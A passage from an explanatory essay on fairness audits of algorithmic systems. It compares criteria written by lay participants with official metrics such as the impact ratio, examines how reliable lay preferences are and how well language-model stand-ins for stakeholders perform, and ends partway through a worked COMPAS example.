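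Eticas's own reports contain slips that an outside reviewer would probably have caught, although they do not overturn the findings. *Invisible No More* prints its average age errors as percentages, although the text makes clear that they are in years. The web summary of the prison audit includes several paragraphs from an unrelated study of period-tracking apps.

Eticas also worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of gender-based violence, to audit VioGén, software that Spanish police use to assess the risk of further violence. In a statement on Eticas' web page *Community-led AI Audits*, the foundation says the partnership contributed to an updated version, VioGén2, and that the audit was "instrumental in saving the lives of women". The foundation knows the survivors and may well be right that the audit helped, but showing that it saved lives would require comparing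 what happened to women under the old and new versions.

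## Do communities and regulators measure different things?

The prison audit in Catalonia found a problem that official tests would have missed, but one audit cannot establish whether affected people generally look for different things than the law requires. A better comparison is to ask people to write their own tests for a system whose usual official tests are well known.

### From rating features to writing criteria

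Researchers began with narrower questions. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) had 329 people rate whether it was fair for a bail tool modelled on COMPAS to use each of eight facts about a defendant. Their ratings concerned procedural fairness, which is about how a system reaches a decision, rather than outcome fairness, which is about the results people receive.

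In other studies, people chose between ready-made outcome metrics. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of these studies. For loans, people preferred decisions that took account of each applicant's repayment rate. For bail, they preferred an algorithm that wrongly flagged the same share of harmless defendants in every group. For predictions of child maltreatment, they wanted both the rate of correct alarms and the rate of false alarms to be equal across groups. None of these is the impact ratio, but people could choose only from the metrics the researchers offered.

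### Eighteen people and a credit model

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people with no training in AI write the criteria themselves. The team is mainly from the University of Glasgow, and Fujitsu helped to fund the study. The participants assessed a logistic regression model, which gives each fact about a loan applicant a weight and adds up the results to predict whether the applicant has good or bad credit. It was right in 76% of test cases. The data came from the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 people by 20 features, including savings, job, age and whether they have a registered telephone.

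Each session lasted about 95 minutes and had four steps:

1. The participant said in her own words what fairness meant to her.
2. A researcher explained eight existing metrics as examples.
3. The participant turned her idea into a criterion, using a software tool. If the tool could not express the idea, she described or sketched it and a researcher programmed it on the spot.
4. She set a threshold and saw whether the model passed.

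The tool had four modules, and the participants produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | What the tool let people do | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing outcome metric | Choose a feature, divide it into groups and apply one of the eight metrics | 15 | 8 |
| Combined metrics | Join several metrics with "and" or "or", or by priority or weight | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | Build a formula from predictions, true results and features | 6 | 5 |
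| Procedural criterion | Say which features may count, and how much | 18 | 12 |

Only 2 of the 15 criteria in the first row concerned features that anti-discrimination law protects, one on age and one on gender. The other 13 compared people by features such as job. Gender and age often appear in the other rows, so the low count does not show that participants ignored sex discrimination. Ten of the 18 procedural criteria would keep certain features out of the model, and gender was a common example.

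All eight combined criteria joined their parts with "and", so the model had to satisfy every part. Half of the new outcome metrics measured how often the model rejected people who actually had good credit, without comparing groups.

Most participants thought about other people's disadvantages as well as their own. Thirteen deliberately imagined themselves in someone else's position, and five drew on their own experience, including an immigrant who had been rejected before. Participants also changed which groups were protected. Researchers who use this dataset normally protect applicants under 25, but one participant added those over 65.

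### Two of the criteria as formulas

One participant applied an existing metric, equal opportunity, to people's jobs:

P(predicted good | truly good, unskilled job) = P(predicted good | truly good, any other job)

In words, among people who really have good credit, unskilled workers should be as likely to get a good rating as everyone else.

Another participant wrote a procedural criterion. If *w* is the weight that the model gives to a feature, the criterion requires all of the following:

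*w*(credit history) ≠ 0, *w*(savings) ≠ 0, *w*(gender) = 0, *w*(age) = 0, and *w*(credit history) > *w*(*f*) for every other feature *f*

The model must use credit history and savings, give no weight to gender or age, and rely most on credit history. An auditor could immediately check that the weights for gender and age are zero. To check that the model relies most on credit history, the auditor would first have to put the features on a common scale, because a weight depends on the unit of measurement. If the bank recorded savings in thousands of euros instead of single euros, the weight for savings would become a thousand times larger without changing any decision.

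### A lender that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose 200 people apply to a lender for loans, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Creditworthy unskilled workers | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Other creditworthy applicants | 80 | 64 | 80% |

The impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, so the lender meets the four-fifths rule. But it fails the participant's criterion, because a creditworthy unskilled worker is half as likely to get a loan as another creditworthy applicant. The gap of 40 percentage points is twice what most participants in the study would have tolerated.

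The lender passes the official test mainly because the test does not cover occupation. Suppose the 70 applicants who are not creditworthy include 35 unskilled workers, of whom the lender approves 4, and 35 others, of whom it approves 7. The overall approval rates are then 24 out of 85 for unskilled workers and 71 out of 115 for everyone else, which gives an impact ratio of 0.46. The official metric would have revealed the problem if the law had listed occupation.

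In other cases the difference comes from the metric itself. Suppose a second lender has 100 male applicants, 80 of them creditworthy, and 100 female applicants, 50 of them creditworthy. It approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody else, so 64 men and 40 women. The lender satisfies equal opportunity, but its impact ratio is 0.63. When groups differ in this way, a lender generally cannot satisfy both the participant's metric and the regulator's, so the participant's metric is not simply a stricter version of the regulator's.

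The participant's metric is also harder to calculate than the impact ratio, because an auditor would have to estimate how many of the rejected unskilled workers were creditworthy.

### Five kinds of difference

An earlier study by much of the same team helps to show how far the differences extend. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, analysed the choices of 26 other people, who used the same dataset but mostly chose from existing metrics. Together, the two studies suggest five ways in which lay criteria can differ from official ones:

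| | Usual official measure | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Features covered | Sex and race, sometimes age | Also job, telephone, dependants and the purpose of the loan |
| Outcome or procedure | Outcomes | Often procedure, or both |
| Individual or group | Groups | Often individuals, or both |
| Threshold | Often an impact ratio of 0.8, by convention | Usually a deviation of 0–20%, and often much less |
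| Whether the system should exist | Rarely part of the audit | Neither study asked |

Communities and regulators differ most clearly in the features they check. Participants in *I think this is fair* selected about six features each, and every feature except the size of the loan was chosen by at least one person. Fifteen of the 26 wanted to check for unfairness towards people without a registered telephone, and one called the use of telephones "just nonsense".

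Participants also paid more attention to individuals. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires the model's answer to stay the same when only one fact about a person, such as her age, changes. They used this or another purely individual metric in 49 of 128 feature-metric pairings. Nobody chose demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for different groups and is the idea behind the impact ratio. But two people in the 2026 study included demographic parity in combined criteria, so lay people do not always reject it and may instead find it insufficient by itself.

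#### Are lay thresholds really stricter?

In the 2026 study, most thresholds were between 0% and 20%. Two of the 18 participants used several levels instead of a single limit, with an intermediate category such as "partially fair". In *I think this is fair*, the average tolerance for the most common pairings was 6% or lower. The paper compares this with a legal benchmark of 20%, which it takes from the four-fifths rule, and concludes that lay people expect more.

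The comparison is unreliable because the two percentages may measure different things. If a tolerance of 6% means a gap of six percentage points, a lender that approved 10% of men and 5% of women would pass, although its impact ratio would be 0.5. A lender that approved 90% of men and 80% of women would fail, with an impact ratio of 0.89. The lay threshold would then be stricter when approval is common and could be more lenient when it is rare. For procedural criteria, the 2026 tool calculated the share of rules that the model followed, so breaking one rule in three counted as a 33% deviation.

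Participants also set their tolerances without seeing the trade-offs of greater fairness. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* describes a survey in which people chose between algorithms with different error rates. They cared most about the resulting crime rate or loan default rate, and least about unfairness between groups. The labels may have exaggerated this difference, since "crime rate" sounds more alarming than "false positive rate". Even so, someone who demands near-perfect fairness when asked about fairness alone may accept less if that level of fairness would lead to more unpaid loans.

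#### Whether to use a system at all

Both studies gave people a working credit model and asked how to judge it. Participants who thought that only a bank employee should decide about loans had no way to express this as a criterion. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) did offer that option. Its two-round survey asked whether AI alone, a human alone or some combination should make various decisions, including decisions about loans, and acceptance of AI fell between the rounds. An impact ratio of 1 would not satisfy someone who chooses "human only". Lawmakers sometimes take the same view, as the EU did when it banned some kinds of social scoring in the AI Act, but auditors usually start work after someone has decided to build the system.

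### Removing a feature leaves its proxies in place

A common objection to procedural criteria is that a model's other inputs can act as proxies for the sensitive features it excludes. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that leaving out sensitive features overlooks these proxies and can conceal or even increase discrimination.

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained a model to predict borrowers' gender from the other data in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. At best, it achieved an AUC of 0.65, meaning that given a random man and a random woman, it would correctly tell which was which 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Age and marital status were the strongest predictors, but credit limits and recent bills also helped. The separate credit models had passed three standard fairness tests, and Navya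 and colleagues conclude that such tests miss structural bias. The evidence does not quite support this, because data can contain clues about gender without a model using them to disadvantage women, and these credit models had treated men and women almost equally.

Data from a real lender provide better evidence of harm. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform. The researchers reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, its loans should be about equally profitable for every group. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for other racial and ethnic groups, so Black borrowers paid relatively little for the risk they posed.

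The platform did not share its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a similar model without race or gender. This model overestimated the risk of default for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors but would have reduced the approval rate for Black borrowers by three percentage points. Leaving them out therefore hurt one legally protected group and helped another. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar loss of accuracy when a model of diabetes risk leaves out race.

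Excluding protected attributes can work better than explicitly correcting for fairness, as it did in the lending simulation in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025). But the data were synthetic, and the paper cautions that proxies for those attributes may be stronger in real lending records.

The objection is sound if the purpose of removing a feature is to make outcomes equal. It applies just as much to regulators, because US lending law forbids lenders to use race or gender in these models. It is weaker against people who think a bank should not consider their gender, whatever the effect on outcomes.

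One participant's combined criterion, which addresses much of the problem, requires that changing an applicant's gender never changes the prediction and that men and women receive good ratings at the same rate. A model that leaves out gender automatically meets the first requirement, but the second would expose any proxy that pushed the groups' rates apart.

However, the auditor has to know each applicant's gender to check the second part. Coots and colleagues had to infer it from first names, because the law stops lenders from collecting this information for most loans. One participant asked why a lender needed data on gender at all, but made an exception for collecting it for statistics.

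### What 18 people can establish

Twelve of the 18 participants wrote procedural criteria. The researchers recruited them through public postings and a university's social media channels, so they were not a random sample of the public. Eleven had a master's degree, and the oldest was 46. Even with a random sample of 18, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who would write such criteria would be about 41% to 87%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited and that they studied only one kind of decision.

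The second study adds participants but is not very independent of the first, because the two share several researchers and the dataset. That dataset dates from 1994 and records loans in Deutschmarks. A present-day lender might not ask about a registered telephone, so part of the participants' interest in unprotected features may come from that one odd question. No regulators took part in either study, so the researchers compared participants' choices with the law and with published accounts of what experts do.

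By offering procedural rules, the tool may also have encouraged participants to write them, but at least 13 of the 47 criteria were of kinds it could not express. Ten excluded a feature, and three were based on overall error rates. The list of 20 features was more restrictive. It did not include disability, for example, so participants could not ask how the model treated disabled applicants.

None of this much weakens the narrower claim that affected people can produce measurable criteria that official tests leave out, because one example is enough to support it and the study provides dozens. A regulator who wanted to know which of these criteria the public would support would need a much larger survey.

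### Priorities in different countries and settings

Larger surveys exist, but they cover general principles instead of criteria. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person imagined receiving medical treatment, applying for a loan or taking a course, and then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Every system had four ethical qualities, drawn at random from 11 that are common in published guidelines.

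Privacy was the most popular quality overall, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The preferences were fairly weak. The statistical model predicts that 56% of people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity instead.

People's order of priorities changed with the setting. Fairness came first for loans, while avoiding harm became more important in medicine. People imagining a course cared less about fairness, avoiding harm and transparency than people imagining the other settings did. An auditor who applied a hospital's list of priorities to a bank would therefore start with the wrong priority.

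Choices also differed by country. In the same comparison of privacy with solidarity, the model's figures imply that about 60% of Australians would choose privacy, compared with 52% of people in China. Chinese participants also gave less weight to fairness, trust, responsibility and avoiding harm. They may hold different values, or they may have answered less consistently, which would also make them appear to care less about everything. Carroll and colleagues' statistical test could not separate the two explanations, and the Chinese participants came from a different survey company.

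The same doubt applies to their most striking result, that 47% of people were "ethically disengaged" and had no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this group may trust institutions to oversee AI, but some of its members may just have answered without much thought.

Other research also finds that priorities depend on where people are and what they do:

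- In the Moral Machine experiment, which *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* describes, people decided what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid an accident. Awad and colleagues found considerable differences between cultures in such dilemmas, as *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* notes.
- In Bangladesh, preliminary results in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggest that perceived harm, users' identity and a system's transparency strongly influence what people consider fair.
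- Jakesch and colleagues found in 2022 that the American public emphasised safety, privacy and performance, while AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness, inclusiveness and dignity first, according to *From Values to Frameworks* (2026). *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of such research, also reports that practitioners' priorities often differ from those of users.

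In Jakesch's survey, experts gave fairness more weight than the public did, which complicates the idea that experts neglect it and the public has to remind them. Members of the same community also disagree with each other. When Zhao and colleagues showed educators in Hawai‘i an example about pineapple picking, most found it offensive, but some saw no bias in it.

### Where the two sides agree

Participants in *I think this is fair* most often selected gender, foreign worker status and age as features. Gender and age are legally protected, and experts often treat foreign worker status as sensitive because it can reveal race or nationality. Eighteen of the 26 participants ranked one of these three first. Participants mostly added to the official list rather than replacing it.

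People agree even more widely on the basic principle. In two experiments with 1,193 people, Lima and colleagues found that participants approved of algorithms that treat people equally regardless of their group, and condemned those that favour historically privileged groups. This held across political views, race and gender. Participants were divided only over algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups, partly because they disagreed about which groups those were. Lay people sometimes agree with experts on questions other than discrimination too. In the triage study, citizens and medical ethicists both prioritised doing the most good with scarce resources.

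Participants' views on what can justify unequal treatment also resemble American law. Sixteen of the 26 participants objected to features such as gender as irrelevant to repaying a loan. According to Coots and colleagues, when a lender's practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, creditworthiness is the only business reason American courts have accepted for it.

The law requires such a reason only when the disadvantage falls on a protected group, while many participants wanted one for any disadvantaged group. The participants' rule would require the lender in the worked example to explain its treatment of creditworthy unskilled workers. The law would require this only if those workers were disproportionately, for example, women or members of a racial minority.

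## Are criteria set by lay people reliable enough for an audit?

Each of the 18 people who wrote criteria for the credit model did so in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have written the same ones a month later. An auditor needs a criterion to have both *validity*, meaning it measures what it claims to measure, and *reliability*, meaning repeated use gives the same answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links validity to systematic errors and reliability to random ones. If a delivery robot's sensor adds 20 centimetres to every distance, its readings are reliable but not valid. If the readings are right on average but vary by 20 centimetres, an auditor cannot trust any single one.

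Auditors can apply many lay criteria reliably once someone has written them down. For example, two auditors checking whether a model gives gender zero weight will agree. It is less clear whether lay people choose the criteria reliably. They might answer differently on another day or if the auditor worded the question differently. Their answers might also be consistent but reflect something other than their views about fairness, such as their own interest in the result.

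### How 110 people judged public-sector systems

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested how well lay people judge the kinds of AI that governments use. They described 13 systems to 110 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The audit went like this:

1. Applicants watched a three-minute video about AI bias and answered two questions about it. A wrong answer excluded them.
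2. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their personal values, such as security and tradition.
3. They read a worked example in which Eric, a fictional social worker, audits a hiring algorithm.
4. Each participant then read about up to three systems and rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5.
5. They also named groups that each system might harm, and said whom its developers should focus on to limit bias.

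The researchers gave each system their own severity code, also from 1 to 5. The published ratings cover 12 of the systems, including these five:

| System | Researchers' severity code | Participants' average risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Evaluating teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |
| Allocating housing programmes | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring student performance | 2 | 3.22 |
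| Optimising renewable energy | 2 | 3.13 |

Participants' ratings rose by 0.14 of a point for each extra point of severity, which adds up to only about 0.56 of a point between the mildest code and the most severe. The effect is statistically significant but small, given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 1. It also measures agreement with the researchers who ran the study, not with independent experts.

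Much of the disagreement comes from one of the 12 systems, the one for teaching materials. The correlation between the average ratings and the codes is about 0.5 with that system included and about 0.75 without it. The researchers considered it "low-risk content tagging". Participants had read that it would assess materials and help standardise them across schools, and their judgement may have been better.

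In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected the system to harm, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They usually noticed race and national origin, but noticed age only 43% of the time and parental status only 29%. A panel would do better than one person. If five people judged independently, all five would miss age only about 6% of the time, but they would still all miss parental status about 18% of the time.

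#### Were their values consistent?

Jackson and colleagues conclude that participants applied consistent fairness orientations while adapting to each system. They base this on the finding that 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from differences between people, some of whom generally gave higher ratings than others. But nobody rated the same system twice, so this finding does not show that participants would give the same system the same rating again. It also does not show that values guided the ratings, because none of the five personal values in the statistical model predicted them.

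Participants gave contradictory answers to the general questions about fairness. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and leave those needs out. At least 39% must have agreed with both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people were unsure what a "main goal" was, so the contradiction may be due as much to the question's wording as to the participants.

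They also report a gap between noticing bias and prioritising it. Participants named veterans as a group at risk more often than they chose them as a priority, but chose poorer people as a priority more often than they named them as at risk. The evidence for this gap is thin, because the standardised residuals, which measure how far a count is from the count expected by chance, reached only about 1.5 in the examples they give, and statisticians usually look for at least 2. A person can also think a system may harm six groups and have good reasons to put one of them first.

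Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no personal stake in the systems, and that Eric's example may have steered them towards social equity. The screening also removed anyone who did not understand the basics of AI bias. The results are therefore better evidence of what lay people can do with some preparation than of what an affected community would decide.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results from a test with a right answer. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, they gave a fairness tool to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, though the researchers still want the tool to check users' understanding before they make higher-stakes decisions.

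### How often moral choices change

Studies of kidney allocation give better evidence of reliability because participants answered the same questions repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a different order.

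When nearly all participants chose the same patient from a pair, individuals also stuck to their own answer about 99% of the time. They were less consistent when opinion was divided. In one such pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. Choices split 53% to 47%, and the average participant gave their usual answer only 86% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of 52 people never changed an answer.

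People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain those departures. Their answers were least stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the more days passed between sessions. Only a third of the people who had passed the attention checks completed the three sessions needed for the analysis, so the rates for the general public could differ.

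#### Different wording, different verdict

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In one data set, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from only three pairs of equivalent requests, so the exact rate is uncertain.

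People who contradicted themselves more often tended to rate requests as less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. An auditor who averaged all the ratings would get a more lenient result than one who kept only the consistent raters. The auditor also couldn't screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

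People's fairness ratings can also be consistent and still reflect something other than fairness. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This affected ratings more than telling people that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A bank could therefore improve its fairness ratings by surveying only customers who got a loan. Ratings also vary with political views. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, ratings of the bail tool's inputs rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale with each step from liberal towards conservative.

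### What goes wrong when a method assumes a fixed preference

Some methods, known as *active learning*, save time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of close passes by a delivery robot a resident would accept, somewhere between 0% and 8%. She asks about 4%, and the resident, who had a near miss that morning, says no. The auditor then asks only about lower figures and settles on just under 4%. If the resident's considered limit is 5%, none of the later questions can reveal it. Asking about random figures would be slower, but the auditor would eventually ask about a figure such as 4.5%, which the resident would accept.

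*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning on simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. A method that treats earlier answers as uncertain evidence recovered well when each case had few features. When cases had many features and preferences changed drastically, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. It also lost its advantage when people decided by a kind of rule the method could not represent. Small amounts of random noise did less damage.

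SEED-SET could have the same problem because it assumes that preferences are fixed. Parashar and colleagues do allow for random mistakes, where a stakeholder with a steady preference occasionally reports it wrongly, and more answers will outweigh these. But if the preference itself has changed, extra answers from before the change make the estimate worse.

In the transplant study, Keswani's team trained models to predict each participant's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

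Even a perfect method would not settle which preference should count. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Their choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

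### Language models as stand-ins for stakeholders

Like SEED-SET, two other papers use language models in place of the people a system affects. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) generates stakeholders and predicts how each would see an AI system's risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) simulates stakeholders exchanging ideas about possible harms. Both papers acknowledge that simulated stakeholders may not capture what real people would say, and the second recommends them only for preparing discussions with real people.

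#### Predicting the average is not predicting the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why stand-ins can look more accurate than they are. They split each answer into two parts:

person's answer = average answer to the question + person's deviation from the average

Suppose residents rate a robot's behaviour 60 out of 100 on average, but a wheelchair user rates it 20, a deviation of −40. A model that predicts 58 for everybody is close to the average but does not reflect her objection at all.

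Ahn and colleagues found this pattern in four public data sets. The models were fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers, but their predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in how people deviated from those averages. Predicting that each person would give the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than using the models in all four data sets. In three, the models' answers were also too alike, with about half to two-thirds of the spread of human answers.

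Human inconsistency explains only part of this failure. In one data set, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Longer descriptions of each person helped only a little. Additional training on human answers made the spread of one model's answers close to that of people's answers, but made the model worse at predicting individuals.

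*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites simulated versions of 2,058 Americans that predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as those people reproduced their own. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because when Ahn and colleagues examined the same participants' data, the average of other people's answers was again more accurate than the model.

#### Which groups the models flatten

Auditors usually want to know about groups rather than individuals, but language models can misrepresent groups when they simulate people's answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people. When the models played someone with impaired vision and answered questions about life with that identity, their answers were usually closer to sighted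 people's imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. Asked about immigration in that role, one model dwelt on not being able to see the border. The models' answers also varied less within each group than real people's did.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and racial identity had the weakest influence. An auditor who compared a simulated Black applicant with a simulated white one might find agreement that does not exist between real applicants. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports good agreement with earlier human studies, but warns that its estimates for minority groups tend to be less reliable.

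Models are not always consistent themselves. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral violations at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, changing the order of presentation changed how the model ranked the moral principles or whether it had a coherent ranking. Training can reduce this instability without improving the judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), swapping the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% after. The trained model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

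*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) gives models a more limited role. Lay people proposed measures against harms such as political manipulation and rated how much they wanted each one. For that harm alone, the 31 proposals allow about two billion combinations, far too many for people to assess. A model aligned with earlier lay ratings therefore estimated how severe people would think the harm was under different combinations. People's own ratings of the proposals remained a separate part of the score, so it would be visible if the model's estimates outweighed them. Barnett and colleagues make clear that the method estimates only how people would perceive a harm.

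### Official metrics have the same problems

It would be unfair to hold lay criteria to a standard that official ones do not meet. Jacobs and Wallach, whose work brought measurement theory into research on algorithmic fairness, showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). Four of their tests of validity, applied here to New York's impact ratio, show how this can happen:

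| Kind of validity | What it requires | How the impact ratio does |
|---|---|---|
| Content | It covers every relevant part of the idea | It covers results but not how the tool reaches them |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of the same idea | A lender that approves creditworthy men and women equally often can still score 0.63 |
| Predictive | It predicts related facts that people can observe | Someone would have to check whether low ratios precede, for example, proven discrimination |
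| Hypothesis | It fits what people already know | A tool that rejects everyone over sixty could score 1 |

The ratio is not perfectly reliable either, because New York's auditors chose different comparison groups. Outside regulated audits, measures can be chosen even more loosely. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), several teams inferred fairness from general performance measures such as accuracy. A system that is wrong about every disabled user can still be 95% accurate if disabled people make up 5% of its users.

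Experts also disagree with each other. Barnett and colleagues, who include specialists in policy, law and journalism, independently rated what each proposal would cost. Their average agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cost is probably easier to judge than fairness.

This is a good argument against rejecting lay criteria and keeping the official ones without testing either, but it does not make the lay criteria more reliable.

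### Ways to make lay criteria more reliable

Repeating some questions has the best evidence, because the transplant researchers learned from it which choices were stable and which were close calls. It can also correct slips. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her slips are independent, the majority of three answers will be her usual one about 95% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of questions to save money. They have not yet shown that filtering or weighting the answers afterwards produces better models.

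Asking more people also helps. Suppose 60 of 100 residents really prefer option A, and each resident gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. The expected vote for A is still 57, so A will probably win, although it might not if only 51 residents preferred it. This assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which was not true of the harm ratings.

Repeating a question does not reveal whether people consistently mean different things by the same word. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, yet both may give the same answers every month. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand a question and checking statistically for differences between groups. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers often rush to build a metric before defining what unfairness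 means in the setting, which undermines validity whoever does the measuring. A written definition gives people something specific to dispute. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) adds that checking a measure against explicit criteria can reveal that the definition itself is ambiguous. The case for written definitions rests more on argument than on trials comparing audits with and without them.

Language models may help test questions before people answer them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has a model create 50 fictional respondents and examines their reasoning for signs that different groups would read a question differently. Real people then answer the revised question, so a poor simulation wastes some time but does not decide the result.

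The evidence for deliberation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Jackson and colleagues recommend it, but their participants worked alone. Matias and Price draw on case studies and earlier research to argue that people with direct experience of a system can improve how evaluators measure its effects and interpret the results. Their argument supports involving these people, but it does not show that a group would reach the same criteria if it met again. A simple test would be to have two similar panels discuss the same system separately, then have each repeat the discussion a month later.

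Some disagreement will remain, and an auditor can report it instead of forcing a single figure. If a panel of residents limits close passes to 2% in one session and 3% in the next, a robot with a rate of 1.5% meets both limits. The residents need to agree on one limit only if the robot's rate falls between 2% and 3%.

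## Whose criteria count when they conflict

Residents who disagree about whether to limit a robot's close passes to 2% or 3% can settle on a figure in between. Other conflicts cannot be settled by compromise, because a system that meets one group's criterion must fail another's, however well its developers build it. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending-prediction tool that ProPublica investigated in 2016.

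### Two kinds of fairness that cannot both hold

ProPublica looked at defendants who did not go on to reoffend. Among them, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups, because Black and white defendants who had it went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together, using four quantities:

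- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- *Precision*, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- The *miss rate*, FNR, is the share of reoffenders to whom the tool gives a low-risk label.
- The *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders to whom it gives a high-risk label.

In any group, these are related by

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

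If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
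| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
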